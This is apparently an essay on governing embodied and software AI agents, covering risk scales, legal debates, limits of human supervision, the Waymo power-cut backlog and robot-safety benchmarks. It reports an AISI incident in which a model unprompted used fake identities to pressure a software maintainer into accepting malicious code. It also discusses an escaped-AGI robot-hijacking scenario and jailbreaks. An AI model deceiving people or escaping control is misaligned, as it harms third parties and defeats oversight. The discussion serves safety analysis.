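The chat assistant's rating starts from their 2025 rating of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which was A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3. Current assistants work alone for longer and cover more subjects, which seems to justify one more level each of autonomy and generality. The care-home robot runs on the same kind of model, so it has the same generality and goal complexity. It rates lower on autonomy because staff would presumably still make critical decisions, such as those about medicines.

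The caged arm and the chat assistant have the same efficacy, because the arm's body makes up for how little it can change. But few people would find the arm as hard to govern as an assistant that can write to strangers and spend money. The two differ only in the other three columns, which are autonomy, goal complexity and generality. Similarly, the care-home robot matches the robotaxi on efficacy and goal complexity and has less autonomy, but it is far more general, so engineers would find it harder to list the situations to test it in.

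These comparisons only partly support the view that breadth matters more. The levels are ranks, and the gaps between them may not be equal, so two extra levels of generality need not outweigh one of efficacy. The higher levels of generality also count only cognitive tasks. A robot that learned to make beds as well as carry trays might rank no higher on this scale, although its range of physical tasks is part of what makes it hard to supervise.

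A single efficacy score also cannot record both the care-home robot's direct effects on a resident, from moving things, and its indirect effects, from persuading her or her daughter to do something. The robot would still rate E.4 if it could not speak, so the scale misses cases like that of the resident who asks for the whole bottle of pills.

The scheme is more useful as a guide to oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent at A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. An agent's generality helps determine whether rules for one sector are enough. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, a 2026 paper on testing agents for government work, has since adopted the same four dimensions.

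The ratings also change when the machine's circumstances do. If the care home connects its robot to the home's bank account, the robot can affect much more, even though its hardware and model are the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore favour reassessing each deployment regularly. They leave open how much an agent can change before it counts as a different one.

### Acting on the world without a body

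Software agents are already gaining ways to act. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools published for agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. It separated tools that only read or analyse information from "action" tools, which change something, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool use. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a whole browser or computer, drove the increase.

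Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool. Software-related tools accounted for 90% of the downloads, and most action tools support medium-stakes work. By these figures, operational reach is growing quickly, but mainly where a mistake would break a program rather than injure someone.

An agent that needs physical work done can also hire a person. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes RentAHuman, a website where agents advertise jobs for people. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads.

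The real market was probably much smaller. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected every publicly visible active post on one day in February 2026 and found 303. These offered 12,049 places for workers, the same number that the site's homepage gave for jobs. Median pay was $25 per worker. Ninety-nine of the posts, about a third, came through channels meant for software, though people can use those channels too. Only 37 posts were marked as completed, and 35 of these showed no places filled. So AI agents have a way to hire people, but there is little sign that they get much done through it.

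Agents can also try to influence people without paying them. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, a model began to act against real people outside the exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

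AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and agents went outside the exercise in only 10 of 122 runs, so the incident cannot show how common such behaviour would be in ordinary use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and a body would have made no difference in the incident or the simulations.

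### One controller and many machines

A very general AI might also use other people's robots as bodies. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if robots become common and someone then develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

Many robots may share a software flaw that lets attackers in. Today, an attacker who takes over a thousand of them must still direct each one in a different setting. With AGI, the attacker could give one broad instruction and leave each robot to work out how to follow it in its own surroundings. Many separately owned machines would then in effect have a single controller, which might be a hostile state, a criminal group or an AGI that had escaped human control.

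The danger depends on what the robots can do. Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous manipulation and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model. They note that a hacked Roomba vacuum cleaner could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Both machines have bodies, but the humanoid is more dangerous because it can do almost anything a person in the room could do. They therefore consider general-purpose robots riskier than specialised ones.

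Their argument assumes that AGI is possible. They cite a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that it could arrive before 2030, and surveys in which researchers expected it later, and they acknowledge that experts disagree on the date. They also assume that robots will be numerous, that many will share a vulnerability, and that an attacker could exploit it before the authorities regained control. The worst scenarios require all of these assumptions to hold at once, and the paper does not estimate how likely that is.

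Vermeer and colleagues find that robots far outnumber the US federal workforce, but their count combines mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, most of which cannot open a door or pick up a tool. Vehicles and drones could still do serious damage if someone hijacked them, but the combination that most worries Vermeer and colleagues remains rare. Humanoid shipments were still in the thousands in 2024.

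Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly. They would mostly restrict robots according to where and how people use them, because mobility and dexterity are useful to attackers as well as owners.

One controller can also gain access to many machines without a break-in. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed a Model Hardware Standard, which Zhu and Cai describe as a common software layer through which agents could discover and operate many different programmable devices. Its purpose is convenience, but if such standards catch on, "having a body" may become less a fixed feature of a system than a permission that its deployer can grant or remove.

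RAND's scenario only partly supports the view that breadth matters more than a body. It is better evidence that general AI and physical machines each make the other more dangerous. The attacker would have no good way to use thousands of machines without general AI, but if the same AI had no machines, it could do only the digital and social harm that software can already do.

### What a body still adds

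Critics of the breadth view can fairly reply that it understates physical harm. A resident can ignore a chat assistant's bad advice about getting out of bed, but she cannot ignore being dropped by a robot that is lifting her. If she breaks a hip, the injury cannot be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup. The robot could drop her without misunderstanding anything, because physical systems also suffer from imprecise sensors, imperfect movements and worn parts, as Zhu and Cai note.

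Bodies also take AI into private places. The care-home robot would work in rooms where residents wash and sleep. It would often be alone with someone who is frail or confused, so there might be no witness if it did something wrong.

The researchers who treat a body as one addition among several accept much of this. Goemans and colleagues say that embodiment shifts a model's capabilities from informational to physical, and that the resulting risks have to be managed differently from how models are tested now. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want stricter oversight for physically embedded systems such as humanoid robots. Their disagreement with people who would treat robots as a separate problem is about whether having a body should decide which rules apply or be one reason among others for stricter ones.

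Those who make this argument have a good answer on irreversibility. According to Stein, agents have already deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake. A company may have a copy of the database, but nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again. But a robot that puts a cup on the wrong tray can move it. Whether people can undo an action depends more on the particular action than on whether it was physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves suggest that reversibility could become a separate part of the efficacy scale.

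The answer on privacy is weaker but still reasonable. Phones and smart speakers are already in bedrooms, and an assistant with access to a resident's messages may learn things that a robot in her room never would. Unlike these, the robot can also physically act in the room, for example by opening a drawer or moving her out of reach of the call button.

The objection is hardest to answer when it concerns injury. A person who has to act on a program's output may refuse, as the software maintainer did and as someone hired through RentAHuman could. A robot that can carry out its own decisions removes this safeguard.

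An AI agent without a body can also act physically with no person in between, for example when it is connected directly to a drone or a laboratory instrument. And a deployer can sometimes put a person back in between, even when the system has a body. If a care home lets its robot carry meals but requires a nurse to hand over every medicine, the robot still has its body and can still hold a conversation, but it can no longer bring anyone pills.

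## The argument that existing law and institutions can cope

A care home can require in its own procedures that a nurse hand over every medicine, without any new law. If it doesn't and a resident dies, courts already know how to judge whether the home was careless. Some lawyers and computer scientists think roughly the same approach can deal with most of the trouble that robots cause, but not all of their reasons are compatible.

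### Balkin's objection to essential qualities

Calo based his case on bodies, unpredictability and social presence, three qualities he thought essential to robots. Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, replied that a technology has no essential qualities apart from how people use it. In the 1980s someone might have said that a mobile phone was essentially for making calls away from home, which is now a minor use. In 1991 the internet seemed to let people send information cheaply and anonymously across borders, but by 1999 it was clear that states could control much of the traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had thought. A legislature that had written an internet code in 1991 would probably have built it around the wrong features.

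Balkin also doubted that having a body is the source of a robot's danger. Computers have always had bodies, and a dropped laptop can break a toe. A robot differs because its program responds to its surroundings and changes them. Harm therefore comes from programmability and interactivity, which software without limbs also has. An algorithm can lock a gate, sell shares, defame someone or console them. A smart home that adjusts the heating, orders groceries and briefs its owner on the day already has physical, economic and social effects. Some harms that cause no physical injury, such as a destabilised securities market, can still be catastrophic.

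Balkin argued that lawyers pay so much attention to physical injury because judges and Congress had earlier chosen to limit liability for the other kinds of harm that software causes. If they had chosen differently, a robot's body would matter less in law.

Balkin still did not think the law had easy answers. "Code is lawless", he wrote of the unpredictability that Calo called emergence. Many people add layers to a robot's software, so an injured person may never find out whose change caused the injury. Strict liability is the traditional solution, but it may discourage innovation and it fits criminal law badly. Balkin also expected firms to be opportunistic. The firm behind the care-home robot might advertise the robot as thoughtful for fetching cardigans, then insist after a resident falls that nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

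Balkin calls his own account of how people treat robots the "substitution effect". People seldom mistake a robot for a living thing, but they let it stand in for a person or an animal in some contexts and for some purposes, and they stop when it suits them. Balkin compares this to a substitute teacher, who takes the class but may not get the pupils' full respect or the regular teacher's pension. The substitution can be emotional, as when a patient blames a surgical robot for a botched operation, or calculated, as when an employer buys robots because they won't join a union.

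The substitution is only partial, which raises hard legal questions. A human night carer lifts residents and listens to them, but she can also refuse a bad order, give evidence about what happened, and lose her job for neglect. A robot might take over only the lifting and listening. Courts would then have to decide which of her legal duties still apply, and to whom. Balkin suggests that they could use legal fictions, such as treating a robot as if it had a guilty mind, so that its owner is liable for it much as an employer is for an employee. Such fictions could keep existing doctrine working for a while, but lawyers would need to choose one for each purpose, and Balkin expects the problem to last a very long time.

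A defender of Calo could accept nearly all of this. Whatever the historical reason, the law treats a broken hip differently from a lost file, so a machine that can injure people will face different rules. Balkin's point about mixed effects also weakens the case for leaving institutions as they are. Governments tend to assign machinery, medicines, finance and personal data to different officials, who are most likely to misjudge a machine whose effects fall under several of these headings. Balkin makes a good case against a law for robots as such, but he doesn't show that the present division of work among agencies is adequate.

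### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, a US appeals court judge, defended general rules more bluntly, telling a conference on internet law that it was hardly a distinct subject. The title of his paper, *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), came from a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, who was proud that it offered no course on horse law. Many cases involve horses, including disputes over sales, races, kicks and veterinary care. But he argued that a student who read every case about kicks would still not understand injury law, and that even a future horse trader would learn more from general courses on property, contracts and injuries.

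This approach seems to suit the care-home robot. Negligence and product liability law cover the resident's fall. A supplier that promised a safe update and sent a faulty one has breached its contract. Privacy law covers the message to a resident's daughter about the resident's dizziness. A legal code for robots would have to restate all these rules, and its drafters might do so badly.

Easterbrook thought attempts to fit the law to computers would probably go wrong, because lawyers know little about computers and their predictions about technology are usually wrong. He expected his own knowledge to be out of date in five years, "if not five months". Courts had not yet settled when researchers could photocopy journal articles, although photocopiers were not new. His advice was mostly to "keep doing what you have been doing", while making rules clearer and creating property rights where they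 were missing, so that people could bargain. Since legislators would make mistakes, he wanted them to start with rights that people could easily trade away.

The history of robotics gives this caution some support. A robot statute written in 2015 could not have mentioned vision-language-action models, because nobody had built them. General law has also kept working. CoMotion's *A Speed Bump for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026) reports that a judge upheld a nine-figure judgment against Tesla over a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot function. The case did not require a special robot code, although the ruling came more than six years after the crash.

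But Easterbrook was writing about intellectual property, where a mistake usually costs money and the parties can often agree on a price. A pedestrian cannot negotiate with a robotaxi company before one of its cars hits her, and a care home resident with dementia cannot negotiate how hard a robot may grip her arm.

General rules can also leave a gap when they assume something that is no longer there, such as a driver. As Perlo and colleagues explain, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 filled this gap by creating a new legal role, the authorised self-driving entity, usually a manufacturer or fleet operator, which takes on liability while the car drives itself. Germany relied largely on a role it already had, the vehicle's "keeper", who is strictly liable for injuries.

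In the best-known reply to Easterbrook, *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) argued that close study of one technology can teach lawyers something about regulation in general. In his account, four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and "architecture", which means the physical world or, online, the code. In a shop, a child can hardly hide being a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children mostly works. In the 1990s, a website's operator could not tell whether a visitor was a child. Similarly, a shopper would notice an employee who followed her around taking notes, but not a website tracking her. Lawmakers can respond to such differences by changing the law or by requiring changes to the code.

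A resident knows when a human carer is in the room and might overhear her, but she may not know whether a robot's microphone is on. A light that comes on whenever the robot records would help her more than a general rule about consent, and somebody has to understand robots to think of requiring one. Lessig's reply is therefore a strong argument for technical expertise in government, but a weaker one for a separate body of robot law, since a privacy regulator could employ engineers with that expertise.

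### Slow adoption as breathing space

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions will have decades to learn about AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to other important technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and people and organisations changing how they work. In their view, most benefits and risks come with use, which spreads slowly where mistakes can kill people.

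One reason is that tests before release miss problems. A widely used program for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Another reason is that machines can't safely learn by trial and error in public. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of learning on real roads.

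Narayanan and Kapoor also think that safety has helped self-driving car companies succeed. Waymo expanded cautiously and came to lead the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Regulation was fairly light and came from several authorities, but companies knew they could lose their permits.

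Current deployment mostly supports the claim about speed. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya's *Physical AI* (2026), a different work from the Shanghai team's paper, cites Anthropic research that found robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of US work time. Politics can also slow adoption. According to CoMotion, New York's governor withdrew a bill to legalise robotaxis in New York City in February 2026 because it lacked legislative support.

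There are signs of a faster phase, however. In October 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoids a year. At that rate, the line would match 2025's worldwide sales of full-size humanoids in less than three days, which implies sales below about 8,200. The line may produce fewer than it was designed to, but if Tesla came anywhere near a million a year, regulators who had planned on having decades would need to move faster.

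In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor qualified their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, acknowledging that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They still prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to drastic measures such as restricting which models companies may release. But resilience requires legislators to provide money and agencies to work together, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is not very good at this. Governments may therefore fail to use the time that slow adoption gives them.

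In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply posted to an online forum, disagrees and treats the governance of superintelligent AI as urgent.

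For robots, a more immediate reply is that their software may change overnight even if the machines spread slowly, as Liu's work on governance lag suggests. The pace of self-driving may also owe much to institutions that other robots lack. Regulators could threaten Cruise's licence because they already licensed vehicles. Perlo and colleagues point out that robots for home care or teaching have no comparable regulatory foundation, and that it is often unclear which regulator would be responsible for them.

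The essay's own counterexample also makes its argument harder to apply to a robot that talks. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast driving and aviation, where safety regulation has worked fairly well, with social media, where it has worked less well. A care-home robot's lifting resembles driving and aviation, but its conversation, which can reach every resident as soon as the home switches it on, is more like social media.

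### Machines that inspectors can find

Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear weapons were somewhat easier to control because making them requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI models have no equivalent physical bottleneck. Robots have something similar, since each needs a factory, motors and a battery. One could therefore argue that bodies make governance easier. Officials can count robots, take them apart and impound them. A software agent might copy itself to another computer, but a humanoid robot that walks out of a care home remains a single machine that someone can retrieve.

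The US government requires drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude, and Perlo and colleagues suggest that similar rules could help keep robots within the places their makers designed them for. Fleet ownership can also help regulators. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, observe that Waymo deploys its automated vehicles only in fleets. A regulator with a concern can deal with one company instead of tracking down thousands of owners.

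Hardware also limits what a robot can do. Batteries run down, onboard computers are small and joints bend only so far. Perlo and colleagues think these limits reduce the risk somewhat, because engineers have to overcome them before robots can become more capable, which gives engineers time to make designs safer. They don't expect the protection to last indefinitely. Research may remove the limits, and AI systems that help design and test hardware could speed up that research.

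This argument concerns the robot's body, but much of the risk depends on the model. If police impound a robot that has hurt someone, copies of its model may keep running in other manufacturers' machines. Calo noted that two identical bodies can run different code, so taking the robot apart won't reveal much. A robot that gets its instructions from a data centre is not limited by its onboard computer. A two-hour battery life also doesn't prevent harm from a fall that takes one second.

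These physical limits also do little about the robot's social effects. An inspector could use a beacon to find out that the robot is in room 12, but not that it is giving the resident bad advice about her pills. Having a body probably makes it easier to govern what a robot moves and touches, but what it says is about as hard to govern as what a chatbot says.

### Whether a safer language model would be enough

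Sceptics could argue that governments should concentrate on the models, because the newer risks of robots are simply the risks of language models, and making the models safe would solve the problem. Their best example is jailbreaking. If a model reliably refused to hurt people however an attacker worded the request, attackers could no longer use words to make a robot use physical force. A developer could also fix the model once and send the update to every robot that uses it, with no need for a robot regulator.

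Perlo and colleagues accept that the risks overlap, but they reply that safety also depends on the robot body and place in which someone uses the model, and on the organisations that build and run it. A developer may release a new model for robots with hardware that is years old and may not suit it. Even a brief malfunction during surgery could kill the patient.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a gap between written and simulated tests, which supports this reply. The sceptics can fairly answer that better models may understand their surroundings better. But a better model will not tighten a loose joint in the robot, or stop a short-staffed care home from leaving the robot alone all night with a resident who is confused and likely to fall.

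### What each argument predicts

These arguments lead to different expectations about supervision, withdrawal and gaps in the law. Some entries below extend an argument to cases its author did not discuss. This is especially true of Easterbrook's argument, which was not about robots.

| If this is right | Supervision | Withdrawal | Gaps in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies have no essential qualities | A robot is about as hard to supervise as software that is equally programmable and interactive | Hardest where people have let the machine stand in for a person | Disputes over responsibility arise for robots and software alike |
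| General rules serve best | Makers and deployers arrange it by contract, and courts penalise carelessness | Ordinary recalls, lawsuits and contract terms are enough | Mostly unclear rules, which courts and small amendments can fix |
| Adoption is slow | People have time to develop monitoring, audits and automatic safeguards | Regulators can suspend an unsafe company before its machines are everywhere | They appear gradually, sector by sector |
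| Bodies make governance easier | Robots are easier to watch than software agents | Robots are easier to remove than software agents | Smaller for movement than for conversation |
| Safer models would be enough | Testing the model does most of the work | Developers replace or repair the model | Rules for language models cover most of them |

Some of the predictions conflict. If Balkin is right that bodies matter little in themselves, regulators should find a robot fleet about as hard to suspend as a comparable online service, whereas the fleet should be easier to suspend if bodies make governance easier. The claims about bodies and about models also suggest different remedies for the same accident. After a care-home robot injures someone, an official who thinks bodies make governance easier would impound that machine and inspect others like it, while one who thinks the model is the problem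 would want to know which other systems run the same model.

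## Whether people can supervise these machines in time

A supervisor can prevent an accident only by intervening before a robot's mistake does harm. If a care robot has to wait for a nurse to hand over every medicine, the nurse can catch a wrong pill. Few of the robot's other actions include such a pause. It sets down hot tea, steers around a walking frame and answers questions without waiting for anyone.

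### Four steps before the harm

To supervise a machine, a person has to notice that something is going wrong, understand what the machine is doing, decide what it should do instead, and correct it. They have to do all of this between the first sign of trouble and the injury.

| Step | Message drafted by a text assistant | Robot already moving |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A reviewer can read every word before it goes out | Someone has to be watching, in person or by camera |
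| Understand | The whole message is on the screen | A movement shows what the robot is doing but not what for |
| Decide | The reviewer can wait, or ask a colleague | The situation changes while the supervisor thinks |
| Correct | Delete it or rewrite it | Stop or redirect a moving weight, which may itself be dangerous |

If a care-home robot drafts a message to a resident's daughter, the home can hold it overnight until a nurse has read it. But if the robot's elbow knocks a cup of tea off a 90-centimetre counter, the cup hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds. No nurse can intervene that quickly, so preventing the spill depends on the robot's software or on a decision someone made earlier, such as where to put the cup. Stopping the robot until it receives instructions can be safe when it is holding a tray, but not when it is lifting a resident, who would be left suspended in the air.

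Problems with a robot are harder to notice in a private room. On a factory floor, a passing worker may see a robot arm moving oddly. A resident's bedroom may have no such witness, and a camera feed would let a stranger watch her undress. The developer may not see much either. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* explains that robot makers have strong reasons to run the model on the robot itself, because a lost connection could otherwise leave the machine without instructions. A chatbot company can check requests as they arrive at its servers, but a model running on a robot may never send its requests to the developer.

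Open-ended work mostly affects the next two steps. When a caged arm leaves its programmed path, anyone with the program can recognize the error. If the care-home robot pulls a blanket off a resident, a nurse who glances in can't tell whether the resident asked for this, the robot is changing the sheets, or it has misjudged how warm she is. The nurse has to find out first, and the right answer for this resident may be wrong for the one next door.

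Robots and text systems differ less sharply than the table suggests. If a nurse had to approve each sentence a robot said in a live conversation, the robot would be useless as company, and a software agent can delete a database before anyone has read its plan. Both kinds of system take some actions that can wait for review and some that can't, but a robot takes many more that can't.

### A hundred mistakes a day

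Rachman and colleagues calculate that a machine that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. That is about one every 14 minutes over 24 hours. Most would presumably be trivial, such as a cup set down slightly off-centre, but a supervisor who has seen dozens of harmless slips may well stop paying attention before the harmful one.

The machine would have to be right 99.99% of the time to make only one mistake a day. A thousand such machines would still make a thousand mistakes a day.

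Small error rates also add up within a single job. If making a bed takes 20 movements and any mistake ruins it, a robot that gets each movement right 99% of the time has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of finishing the job. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* gives a similar success rate, 80–90%, for current robot models in controlled benchmarks. This calculation simplifies real jobs, in which a robot can often retry after a slip, but a dropped sheet can also make the next movement harder.

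Hiring people to catch all these errors one by one would cost too much, but a company can look for recurring errors in data from its whole fleet. Grab, which is piloting delivery robots in Singapore, starts with simulation and a few robots before it expands, and then monitors their performance in use. Its chief technology officer told a summit that "there's a long tail of issues that could emerge", according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Speakers at the summit favoured continuous monitoring over a single certificate before sale. Monitoring should reveal a bad update or a weak gripper fairly quickly, though usually only after a few people have had accidents.

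### Fifty helpers for a thousand robots

Another arrangement is to let each robot work alone and send a request to a remote helper when it is unsure. This looks economical. Suppose that 1,000 robots each ask for help twice an hour and that a helper needs 1.5 minutes to deal with each request. Every hour then brings

1,000 × 2 × 1.5 = 3,000 minutes of work,

which is 50 hours of work, so 50 helpers are busy on average. The company would need somewhat more than 50, because requests arrive unevenly and a team with no spare time never catches up after a busy spell.

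If all 1,000 robots ask at once, 50 helpers have 20 requests each, and they need 20 × 1.5 = 30 minutes to clear the queue. The last robots wait 28.5 minutes before anyone even looks at their problem. More helpers shorten the queue, at a price:

| Helpers on duty | Time to clear 1,000 simultaneous requests |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 minutes |
| 100 | 15 minutes |
| 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1.5 minutes |

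To clear the queue in five minutes, the company would have to employ six times as many people as it needs on an average day. It would need far fewer if the robots ran into trouble independently, but robots that share a model or a city may all run into the same trouble at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

People could not keep up with requests from self-driving taxis on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

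City officials described the consequences more bluntly at a hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge in requests from the cars also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, which delayed the people trying to get the cars moved. One response to the city took almost an hour.

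Waymo's staffing figures allow a rough check of the calculation above. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one helper for every 43 cars. With the whole fleet running, that allows 1.4 minutes of help per car per hour, less than half what the thousand imaginary robots needed. Suppose that 1,500 cars in San Francisco ask for help at once and each request takes 1.5 minutes. Seventy helpers would need about 32 minutes to handle them all, even if they stopped helping cars in every other city.

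This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The staffing figure comes from two months after the power cut, the 1,500 cars may not all have stalled at the same time, and the minute and a half is an assumption. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven self-driving companies the office asked refused to disclose how often remote helpers step in. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a company has enough helpers for an ordinary day, let alone for a blackout.

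The real queue was probably worse than simple division suggests. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and a car that has lost its connection can't join the queue.

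Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, and it matters for testing such systems, because an inspector who examined a single car at a single dark signal would have found little wrong. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance.

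Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. It responded to the shortage of human judgement partly by giving the cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark signals "more decisively" and request confirmation less often. This may well be safer for traffic, but it means that a growing fleet can push a company towards supervising each machine less.

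Delay also limits remote help. The companies that answered the senator's office reported average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and there is no federal limit. The typical delay for Waymo's overseas helpers is 250 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 3.5 metres, and the helper still has to think and reply. Delay hardly matters when a car is stopped at a junction waiting for advice, the case remote assistance suits best, but it would matter a great deal when a robot is carrying a resident.

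Remote helpers also make mistakes. The companies assured the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote helper gave the car incorrect information.

### Whether the robot recognises danger

Waymo's remote helpers respond when a car sends a request but do not watch the cars, so the first of the four steps, noticing a problem, depends on the car. A care home that relied on remote helpers would likewise depend on its robot to detect when something was wrong.

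Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a series of tests for this, named after Isaac Asimov, whose stories gave robots laws against harming people. The first dates from March 2025. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that models steered with "constitutions", or written rules of behaviour, reached at most 84.3% agreement with the desired behaviour.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, made the second version harder and closer to real accidents. They started from American hospital records of injuries and from industrial safety standards, used AI models to turn these into scenarios, and had people label the correct answers. ASIMOV-2.0 has three parts:

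- 319 written scenarios, such as a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likeliest injury, rate its severity and judge whether a proposed action would help.
- 287 short artificial videos in which a scene may turn dangerous. The model has to recognise the risk and give the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.
- 164 images, each with a physical limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The model has to point to objects that the robot may handle.

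When risks were described in writing, the best models of September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, averaged 92.3% at naming the most likely injury. They did worse at judging what an action would do, with a top score of 74%. On video, accuracy at recognising the risk fell by 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models had to respect a robot's physical limits, they pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

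Timing was also a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last chance to intervene within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos, and its average error was 0.75 seconds, long enough for a cup of tea to fall from a table to the floor. Smaller, faster models, which would best suit a robot's onboard computer, were generally weaker. A robot maker may therefore have to choose between a model that detects danger more often and one that reacts sooner.

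These results are more than a year old, and some of the weaknesses look fixable. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robot model on just 200 additional examples, it broke fewer physical limits than any other model they tested. Google reports that its newer planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, beats its predecessor and rival models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. In Google's tests, it halted a humanoid when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. It seems less reliable at tracking a task's progress. It identified which fifth of a task had been reached only 57.4% of the time, and its average error in finding a key moment in a video was 0.96 seconds.

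The successor test, ASIMOV-Agentic, is more relevant to supervision. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a human to step in when it is uncertain. Her announcement reports no scores.

An AI system may also recognise a hazard without acting on it. The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test with 750 simulated household tasks, 450 of them hazardous. Models rejected only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. In another test, AGENTSAFE, even models with strong perception almost never refused. In a third, IS-Bench, which checked whether robots dealt with risks in the right order, prompting them to reason about safety made them safer but worse at finishing the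 job. Most of these tests use simulated homes, and the models tested are now old.

Training a robot only on safe tasks may not make it safer and can even make it more dangerous. *HazardArena* (2026) uses pairs of scenes with the same layout and the same required movements, only one of which is dangerous. For example, a robot might pour water into a bowl in one scene and onto a plugged-in extension lead in the other. Training on the safe tasks made robot models more skilful, and so also better at carrying out the dangerous ones. Robots also inherit language models' weakness to manipulated instructions, so a supervisor in a care home, for example, can't assume that a robot is following the home's orders and not someone else's.

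### What today's best models still fail to see

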